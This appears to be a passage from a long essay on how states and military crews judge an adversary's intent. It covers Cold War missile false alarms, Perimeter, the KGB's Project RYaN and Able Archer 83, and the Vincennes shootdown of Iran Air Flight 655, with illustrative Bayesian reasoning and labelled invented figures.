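In June 1980 the matter was over once officers knew there were no missiles. When a missile is real, they also have to work out where it is going and why. On the night of 14 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, notes that launches from there were not unusual. But the "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers convened a threat assessment conference. It ended five minutes later, when better tracking allowed them to determine, without having to ask Moscow, that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

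American procedure also included the NUCFLASH conference, which covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained launches. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a single submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The object was part of a rocket falling out of orbit. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), officers considered a NUCFLASH call and, strictly speaking, should have made one. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a 1976 agreement that let the United States and the Soviet Union use NUCFLASH messages to explain an incident to each other.

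A state can also declare its intent before a launch. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. If a missile then appears at the announced time and place and on the expected heading, the launch is much more likely to be innocent. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but the notice would not account for extra missiles or a different heading. Software could compare a track with a list of announced launches without inferring motives, provided someone had entered the notice.

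On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Notice of the launch had not reached the people who needed it. The rocket flew higher than earlier research rockets from the site. To a Russian radar crew, a multistage rocket climbing steeply from that direction resembled a missile fired by an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Inter Press Service describes it as looking like the start of a US attack. Even a single missile was worrying, because Russian planners feared that one nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger strike.

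Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier through diplomatic channels, but nobody had passed the message on to the radar crew. The radar warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said he had activated his nuclear command system, including the briefcase that Russian leaders carry to confer and, if necessary, authorise a launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen.

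The radar had worked properly. It had detected a real rocket, and the crew lacked only the explanation that Norway had already supplied.

Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, ranked the Norwegian rocket incident as the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Sceptics reply that the system worked, since the crew reported an unknown object, the leaders were informed, and tracking ruled out an attack before anyone fired. If Russia still followed the procedure that Podvig describes for 1983, its leaders would also have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. The sceptics seem to have the better case about that day, when relations with Washington were fairly good, but a lost launch notice could have mattered much more in a severe crisis.

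### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack had killed or cut off its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

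Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, said the leadership also had to activate the system first, which it would do in a crisis. By his account, people judged the political situation in advance, and the sensors only had to establish whether explosions had occurred and communications had failed. Much of what is known about Perimeter comes from such testimony, and the National Security Archive thinks only Russian declassification could clarify how the system developed.

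The American conferences let people consider the political situation until the last moment, although in 1979 and 1980 the sensor data made this unnecessary. In 1995 Russian leaders also had time to reconsider, but the radar crew lacked the one piece of information that would have explained the launch. Perimeter gave people less chance to reconsider once it was active and the leaders were out of contact, but it waited for explosions, which are harder to mistake than a missile's plume. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate did not have to act on an unconfirmed warning.

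However, the leaders' judgement could go out of date. If a crisis eased after they had activated Perimeter, its sensors would not register the change. An accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications failure might also have met the same conditions as an attack. The officers in the bunker would then have had to decide what had happened while unable to reach the people who knew most about the crisis.

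## Project RYaN, the Soviet attempt to compute American intent

Project RYaN was a Soviet attempt at strategic warning, meant to establish whether the United States was going to attack. The false alarms of 1979 to 1995, by contrast, concerned attacks that seemed to have started already. RYaN comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents write VRYAN, with an extra initial for "surprise". Soviet officials used the name for both a computer model that compared Soviet and American power and a worldwide collection programme in which intelligence officers watched for signs that Western governments were preparing for war.

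Historians know about the model mainly from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015 but blacked out many passages, including most that would identify its sources.

### A model of relative power

The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that without such a model it could no longer assess the balance with the United States. The database held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but they reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret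 figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program fixed the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union on the same scale.

| Soviet rating | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The rating the model had produced by 1984 |
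| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

One partly blacked-out passage adds that the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of falling below 40. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any such plan, and the model apparently had no connection to military operations.

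The rating measured relative power, and KGB analysts inferred intent from it solely by assuming that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to attack. Canada and Britain would presumably have scored well below 40 on the same scale, yet neither expected an American attack. The United States also had a much greater advantage in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union.

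The choice of inputs probably also exaggerated the danger. Industrial output and manpower mattered in a war that lasted six years, but in a nuclear war an attacker has to worry about how many of the other side's warheads would survive. The Board cites American simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. This would have alarmed a Soviet planner, but some 1,500 warheads could still have hit the United States and its allies, which gave an American president good reason not to attack however badly the Soviet economy was doing.

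Nobody could test the premise, either. The lowest rating the Board reports is 45, still above the critical threshold, so the absence of an American attack up to then was not evidence against the model. Developers of modern forecasting software can at least test their predictions against frequent events.

It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders, who reportedly received its results every month. The Board suspected that the model impressed them because almost all were trained as engineers. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's history office, reports that the KGB used the program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

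Soviet computing may not have worked as well as this account suggests. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer cite files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that mention software and algorithm problems its officers apparently never solved. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, said that Soviet computer projects tended not to be implemented. These comments may refer to a separate attempt to process indicators by computer, so they do not show that the model failed.

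### What the watchers looked for

In May 1981 KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told a closed conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) were to look for the preparations. KGB stations in the West received their first instructions that November.

Moscow sent more urgent orders in February 1983, when the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. According to the Board, Soviet sources gave the missile a range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit command posts around Moscow with almost no warning. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. In the orders, Moscow assumed that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack itself, and that officers could detect what governments did in between.

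The KGB most wanted agents who could report the decision to attack. An East German report of 1986 admitted that the two services had not managed this, so their officers had to rely on what outsiders could observe. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) groups these signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic indicators. Schaefer and colleagues put the total at 292. The six below all have ordinary explanations.

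| Indicator | Area and number | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | Political 1.1.6 | A budget meeting or a state dinner |
| Leading officials and their families returning early from holiday | Political 1.2.4 | Illness, a scandal or a close vote in Congress |
| Staff working in government offices in the evening and on Sundays | Political 1.2.5 | A budget deadline or a hurricane |
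| A mass campaign for blood donors | Civil defence 3.2.1 | A seasonal shortage |
| The largest museums closing | Civil defence 5.1.1 | Repairs or a strike |
| Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of meat | Economic 2.2.2 | Drought, disease or expensive feed |

The value of an indicator depends on its likelihood ratio, and for most of RYaN's indicators that ratio must have been close to one. If, in a hypothetical case, blood drives took place in 30% of the weeks before an attack and in 20% of ordinary weeks, the ratio would be 1.5. An analyst who had put the odds of an attack at 1 to 10,000 should then raise them to 1.5 to 10,000, a change hardly worth reporting.

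Ten indicators of that strength would multiply the odds by about 58, to roughly 1 to 170, if they were independent. They would not be, because one event could trigger several of them. A hurricane could keep officials in their offices, fill the car park, bring ministers back from holiday and start a blood drive. An analyst who counted these as four independent pieces of evidence would repeat the error of the Soviet satellite system in September 1983.

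Fischer, in his commentary on the Stasi files, finds no sign that either service ranked its indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. If he is right, analysts had no consistent way to turn their observations into a probability. The entry on museums makes the problem worse because it covers closures by the authorities "under the pretext of repair work", so an officer could report a closure even after discovering that the museum really was being repaired.

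Some entries were much more informative because they described events that seldom happen in peacetime outside exercises. The KGB told its officers to look for crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft that were not normally on alert, and for a request to use nuclear weapons arriving at NATO headquarters. But these events were also harder to observe, and a surprise attack might not have needed many visible preparations, since the United States kept about a third of its strategic forces on permanent alert. Fischer suspects that the people who drew up the list had Hitler's invasion of 1941 in mind and assumed that NATO would prepare for war much as the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would.

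### Exercises and the orders to report

NATO held Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's false alarm. In this annual exercise, headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It concluded Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres during which the United States flew 19,000 troops to Europe, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

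That year's exercise was more realistic than previous ones. NATO tried out new procedures for sending nuclear orders, and its forces moved, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages to general alert, instead of being at general alert throughout as in earlier years. The Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. Schaefer and colleagues think Able Archer and the manoeuvres before it would have matched several entries in the catalogue, including large troop movements by air, the issue of protective clothing and changes in military communications.

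Military exercises are hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack because they rehearse what people would do in a war. The more realistic the exercise, the closer the likelihood ratio of its visible parts comes to one. An observer would need to see something that only a real attack would involve, such as live warheads leaving storage or the president moving to a bunker, but a good exercise might simulate even those.

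Soviet planners expected an attacker to use an exercise as cover, and in their own war games NATO always attacked out of a large training manoeuvre. For anyone who believed this, an announced exercise was a reason to worry, although an announcement would normally help, as it does with a missile test. The KGB catalogue does not seem to settle whether an exercise should raise or lower suspicion. One entry describes units at higher readiness staying in their training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises". Under two others, officers were to disregard unusual staff work and extra intelligence summaries if they were connected with a large NATO staff exercise.

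The collection orders also affected what officers reported. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report on RYaN every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Much of what is known about their work comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. By his account, none of the London officers who handled political reporting believed that an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow had asked for. In March 1984 the station relayed a British newspaper's report of a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England, in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". When officers passed on a story about a local appeal for blood donors, headquarters singled it out for praise.

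According to the Board, such reports usually reached Moscow without context or a named source, seemed to confirm what headquarters feared, and led headquarters to ask for more. Gordievsky called this a "vicious circle". In Bayesian terms, a report that officers would have sent whether or not an attack was coming is no evidence of one. And if ten stations work from the same list and know which answers earn praise, their reports are not ten independent observations.

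RYaN's circular reporting did not always produce alarm. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said that RYaN amounted to regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. The surviving monthly summaries, from 1986 to 1989, are fairly calm. The one on Able Archer 87 correctly describes NATO as simulating the move from peace to war. Historians have not found the summary for November 1983, which would be the most useful.

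### Signals, indices and what a state can know

The political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), helps explain what the KGB was trying to do. A signal is something a state says or does to communicate, and its meaning depends on a shared understanding. A promise not to attack is a signal, and a lying government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behaviour that observers believe would be difficult or expensive to fake because it is tied to what the state can really do or wants.

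RYaN was mostly a search for indices. It made sense to prefer these to American assurances, which the Soviet leadership did not trust. Officials parking at the White House, for example, were not doing so to mislead the KGB. But a full car park, though good evidence that officials were meeting, revealed little about what they were discussing. An index also loses its value once the other side knows that someone is watching it. Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf in 1984 that they had to avoid being deceived.

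Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how governments judged their adversaries' intentions, using British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders tended to rely on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings, while intelligence organisations concentrated on military capabilities, which they were better equipped to measure. The KGB's model is an extreme example of the intelligence organisations' approach.

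Andropov's own views were less mechanical. In July 1981, two months after he launched the collection programme, he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong."

Andropov was right to be unsure of American intentions, if Sebastian Rosato is correct. Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15) argues that states can almost never be confident that another great power means them no harm. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide or misrepresent them. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as a country's weapons, ideology or past behaviour, and most of it is compatible with both peaceful and aggressive aims. Even a correct reading may become outdated, because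 leaders change their minds and lose office.

Other scholars reply that this standard is too high. A government seldom needs certainty, only a sense of whether an attack has become more or less likely, and sacrifices by the other side can help it judge that. Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can show it is trustworthy by making concessions that an aggressor would consider too great a sacrifice. The 1987 treaty in which the superpowers gave up their intermediate-range missiles is a good example. A RYaN summary from that September covers the planned elimination of the missiles under the project's usual heading about indicators of a sudden nuclear attack.

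Rosato's argument seems strong against any claim to have detected intent with confidence, but weaker against a claim that the odds have changed modestly. It also applies more to long-term intentions than to immediate ones. An observer may have good evidence that a rival is not about to attack this week, even without being able to know whether it will be hostile in ten years.

### Was the war scare real?

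Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983. The Board concluded that some of them genuinely feared an American first strike and that Able Archer worried them. Its best evidence is what the Soviet military did, often in secret and at some cost. The navy cut the time submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours before 1980 to 20 minutes by the mid-1980s. In January 1983 the armed forces added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. In 1984 the Politburo kept army trucks away from the harvest so that units would stay ready, which it had not done since before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

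During Able Archer, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other military flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved some nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The Board inferred that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack. It also admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge and that US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

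Fischer also thought in 1997 that the fear was real, though exaggerated. He identified US military operations as a cause that American analysts had largely overlooked. From early 1981, US bombers flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last moment. That summer, a fleet of 83 American and allied ships slipped past Soviet surveillance into northern waters. The aim was largely to keep Soviet commanders guessing about what would come next, so parts of the US government were deliberately making American intent harder to infer while the KGB was trying to infer it.

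Simon Miles disputes the whole story in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states. He argues that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983 and that Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. The Stasi files support the first claim. On the day the exercise began, an East German general recorded that Moscow had not yet made any central decisions about RYaN. The KGB did not set up its special division to run the project until July 1984, and systematic East German collection began only in 1985.

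Fritz Ermarth, the CIA's senior analyst for the Soviet Union in 1984, was also sceptical. He thought the CIA knew Soviet military procedure well enough to tell real preparations from "rattling their pots and pans". Politburo records also support the sceptics. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told his colleagues that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies opposed a first strike. Fischer has since become more sceptical. He now describes Soviet leaders as nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots", and says Gordievsky's cables had mesmerised him too.

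The evidence about Able Archer is thin. Gordievsky is the only source for an urgent telegram that supposedly told KGB stations on 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert, and nobody has published its text. Some senior Soviet officers later said they had never heard of the exercise. The National Security Archive points out that Soviet analysts knew it as part of Autumn Forge, so the officers could have been worried about it without knowing its name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became head of the General Staff in 1984, did not remember Able Archer but considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

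The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is good evidence that Soviet leaders worried for several years about a surprise attack, since they spent money to guard against one, but little evidence that they believed an attack was coming in the second week of November 1983. Robert Gates, who oversaw the CIA's analysis at the time, takes roughly this position, which fits the record better than the claim that war nearly broke out or the claim that the scare was entirely invented.

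### How American analysts read Soviet fear

American analysts had to infer intent too, and they were overconfident. In May 1984 US intelligence agencies wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They conceded that they had inadequate information about the leadership's state of mind and had not examined in detail how Moscow might have viewed recent NATO exercises. In August they repeated the judgement almost word for word, and attributed the talk of war to propaganda.

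Much of their case was that the Soviet Union would have put all its forces on alert if it had feared an attack, but had alerted only some air units. The Board objected that US intelligence had not observed a force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so nobody knew whether fear would produce one. A government afraid of provoking an attack might well raise readiness quietly and in a few places. Analysts had also assumed that units they had no information about were at normal readiness. The lack of a wider alert was therefore weak evidence that the Soviet Union did not fear an attack, much as Petrov's empty radar screens had been weak evidence that no attack was under way.

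CIA director William Casey sent President Reagan a different reading in June 1984. He distinguished political bluster from measures with "large costs", such as keeping soldiers in service past their discharge dates, and thought such measures made the Soviet expressions of concern more believable. This is close to Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, which also applies to the secret KGB orders. If Moscow had meant the West to read the orders, they were a signal and might have been propaganda. American analysts decided in 1985 that Moscow very probably had not meant this, which made the orders better evidence of real concern.

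Reagan called the indicators in Casey's memorandum "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had trouble believing that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The Board calls this kind of reasoning mirror-imaging. Soviet leaders lacked his inside knowledge of American intentions. But reports from travellers made McFarlane uneasy, including one from a close friend who had heard Russians speak of "going to general quarters". Reagan was also unsure. In March 1984 he had asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only "huffing and puffing". No record of the answer has turned up.

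During Able Archer, the decision about how to respond to Soviet moves fell to officers who knew nothing of this debate. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. When he learned that some Soviet air units had gone on higher alert, he recommended that American forces not raise their readiness in response. The full extent of the Soviet alert did not become clear until two weeks after the exercise. The Board describes his advice as "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that the Soviets might be afraid.

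It was probably good advice. The KGB's catalogue of the following year lists a rise in the readiness of American nuclear forces in Europe as one of its main military indicators, and Soviet observers would have seen a real alert in the middle of an exercise they already distrusted. But if the Soviet alert had been the start of an attack, the advice would have left American aircraft exposed on the ground. Perroots seems to have been troubled by how little he had known. When he retired in 1989, he wrote to the Board and others to complain that intelligence agencies had never dealt with the episode properly.

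### Weighing several scenarios

The Board thought the problem would have remained even with better analysts. It recommended that on questions of national survival, intelligence agencies should replace the single best answer with a few complete scenarios, weighing each by the probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of rejecting it if it is. The Board called this a comparative risk assessment.

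The table applies the method to the three scenarios that the Board suggested for 1984. The numbers are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders are using propaganda to slow the American build-up | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Soviet factions are exaggerating the threat for domestic reasons | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Soviet leaders fear an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15 |

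A president given only the most likely scenario would read that the war scare was propaganda. Judging by the last column, he should pay most attention to the least likely scenario, because a provocative exercise could start a war if Soviet leaders are afraid and Washington dismisses their fear. He could make the next exercise less alarming without believing that the fear was real.

The probabilities would still be guesses, and so would the estimates of harm. An official could get a preferred policy by making the estimated harm from one catastrophe large enough. Soviet leaders could have used the same reasoning to justify RYaN, since even a small chance of an American attack would have been very dangerous to ignore.

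It would also help to estimate the harm of acting on a scenario that turns out to be false. The Board considered this only briefly, noting that if Washington had wrongly concluded that Soviet leaders were afraid, it would probably not have done anything to make war more likely. For the Soviet Union, the harm depended on the response. If its leaders had put the probability of an American attack at 1%, the harm of being struck first at 100, and the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake at 90, the expected harm would have been 1 from waiting and at least 89 from striking first. Sending officers to count cars did very little harm by comparison, provided that nobody in Moscow treated their reports as grounds for a strike.

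## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 and studies of how crews judge threats

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The cruiser's crew had seven minutes to judge whether the approaching aircraft was a threat, and they decided that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them.

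The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers able to track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its data on tape, which investigators could compare with the crew's testimony. The radar worked well, but its operators could not use it to tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out afterwards that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to identify them from other evidence, such as the code sent by an aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries from the ground or ships. Airliners and military aircraft both use "Mode III" codes, but only military aircraft use "Mode II".

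### Seven minutes

The table follows the chronology in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The right-hand column relies partly on what the crew remembered later.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, civilian code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
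| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship began radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that Iranian F-14s used |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told headquarters that it would shoot down an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him |
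| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire. Two operators later remembered the aircraft starting to descend |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports of falling altitude began, and the captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The missiles left the ship. The identification supervisor remembered an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots |

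Flight 655 climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, and it never sent a military code. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The supervisor selected Flight 655 on his console as it took off, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies had to be moved by hand, and he left it around the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so a reply from a parked military aircraft could have reached the ship. The code appeared only briefly, and Aegis never attached it to the flight's track.

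The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain, because they came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console showed the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects data that do not fit. The U.S. Department of Defense also considered the simpler possibility that he had read out the falling range and others had taken it for altitude.

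*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history written for the US Navy, offers another explanation. The Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as number 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship, the frigate USS Sides. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 chronology gives some support to this account, as it records that an operator briefly selected track 4474 at 06:52, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The investigators ruled out two aircraft having the same number on the ships' data link at once, but that would not exclude a number passing from one aircraft to another.

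If Cox is right, the crew may have had less need to distort anything, but they still accepted a report they could have checked. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a console in front of him that showed the altitude, but he told investigators he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Three others on watch supported the coordinator, though it is unclear whether they reached their view independently.

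The crew's memories are also suspect. Thirty-three seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell, Aegis recorded an altitude of 7,800 feet. Some crew members who remembered a diving fighter may have been remembering that reading. The mistaken account then spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first described the aircraft as diving, faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor.

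### Why an attack seemed likely

The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 06:43. At 06:50 one of its two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room. Rogers was concentrating on the boats and learned of the aircraft only about four minutes before he decided to fire at it.

He also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with the US Navy in April. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate, the USS Stark, whose crew had failed to recognise the threat.

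Most of the indicators Rogers listed for the investigators were true, but many were weak because an airliner would have shown them too. Flight 655 was gaining speed because it had just taken off. It was heading for the Vincennes because the ship had manoeuvred to within a mile of the centre of the flight's airway.

The unanswered warnings were also weak evidence. UPI (1988) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, counted seven warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive and four on the civilian distress frequency. Only one request for identification specifically addressed the airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, and the Vincennes could not hear the pilot talking to air traffic controllers. A pilot busy with his climb might well have missed the warnings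 or thought they were for someone else.

Experience in the Gulf may have made the silence seem more threatening. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those aircraft were airliners. That low count reflects which aircraft crews chose to challenge, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one Gulf control centre in a week around that time.

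An invented example shows how much the two false reports mattered. Suppose the gunfight had already raised the odds of an attack to 1 to 20. If the equipment displays an F-14 code for 50% of attackers and, by mistake, for 1% of airliners, that reading multiplies the odds by 50, raising them to 2.5 to 1. If operators report a descent for 80% of attackers and 2% of airliners, a report of a descent then multiplies the odds by 40, raising them to 100 to 1.

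But operators who already believe they are watching an F-14 might report a descent for half of all airliners. The likelihood ratio of the report would then be only 1.6, and the odds would reach 4 to 1. Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with no military code, and that data would have lowered the odds to about 1 to 200.

American commanders disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the report was decisive. He argued that an attacker could climb, fly along an airway and send a civilian code, and that the aircraft was still low enough to attack.

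These readings should have made an attack seem less likely, because airliners almost always climb after take-off and send civilian codes, while attackers do so only some of the time. Crowe was right that none of the readings could rule out an attack, but a captain who reasons that an attacker might do anything an airliner does will find no evidence against an attack.

### The same track on another ship

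About 18 miles away, Commander David Carlson of the USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and had also heard that it was an F-14. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he recalls judging it no threat because it was slow, climbing, emitting no radar signals and well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Carlson judged the aircraft's intent correctly even though he mistakenly believed it was an F-14. He gave this account years later and was a critic of Rogers, but the 1988 investigation records much the same reasons.

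Carlson had an easier task, since he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not coming straight at him. When he heard Rogers announce that he would shoot, he began to doubt himself. The Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team, and he thought, "He must know something I don't know." He did not pass on his judgement. Some of his own crew had recognised the transponder code as a pilgrim flight's. They said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

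The gunboats' intent is also in dispute. The U.S. Department of Defense accepted that the boats had shown hostile intent by closing on the American ships. The U.S. Naval Institute case study argues that they turned towards the Vincennes only after Rogers had received permission to fire, and that his ship was by then in Iranian waters. Cox agrees about the ship's location. If the case study is right, the crew feared a coordinated air and sea attack partly because they had already misjudged the boats.

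Fogarty concluded that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". He wanted Washington to tell Iran that American ships would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected the message because ICAO was already dealing with the matter. The rule would have worked rather like a missile launch notice, because pilots could have shown they were harmless without American crews having to guess. It would also have put the burden of proof on airliners, and Flight 655, which was bound for only 14,000 feet on a short trip, would have been too low to be presumed harmless.

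### Recognition and stories

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's early findings and a computer display it produced. The researchers drew on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making. According to this theory, experienced people usually recognise a situation as a familiar kind and recall what tends to happen next and what to do about it, rather than comparing a list of options.

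When the evidence does not match anything familiar, people may instead build a story that explains it. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had developed this idea, called explanation-based reasoning, from studies of jurors. An officer might reason that a fighter has taken off to support the gunboats, has switched off its radar to hide and is ignoring warnings because it means to attack. Each part of the story makes the others more believable. But an airliner that left late and has a busy pilot would also explain the silence and the lack of radar signals, without any hidden motives.

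An analysis of command teams found that 87% of the exchanges they used to assess a situation involved matching it to earlier experience, and 12% involved building a story. In 94% of cases, teams chose what to do by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. These figures do not establish that recognition gives the right answer more often than building a story does.

In simulated missions with many ambiguous aircraft, experienced teams made errors much like those made on the Vincennes. They confused track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment throughout a scenario despite new information. Others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what a similar aircraft had done. Because the researchers knew what each simulated aircraft was doing, the simulations are better evidence of such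 errors than the testimony of a crew under investigation.

### Which cues officers use

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises later studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles. The researchers identified 18 cues for judging threats and weighted each by how often and how early participants used it. Participants typically looked at only 6 to 13 of them. The table applies the six most important cues to Flight 655.

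| Cue, most important first | What the Vincennes crew had | Could it separate an F-14 from an airliner? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Take-off from Bandar Abbas | Hardly, because both used the airport |
| Transponder code | A report of a military code | Yes, but the code was not from this aircraft |
| Intelligence | F-14s at Bandar Abbas and warnings of an attack | No, although it raised the prior |
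| Altitude | Reports of a descent | To some extent, but the reports were wrong |
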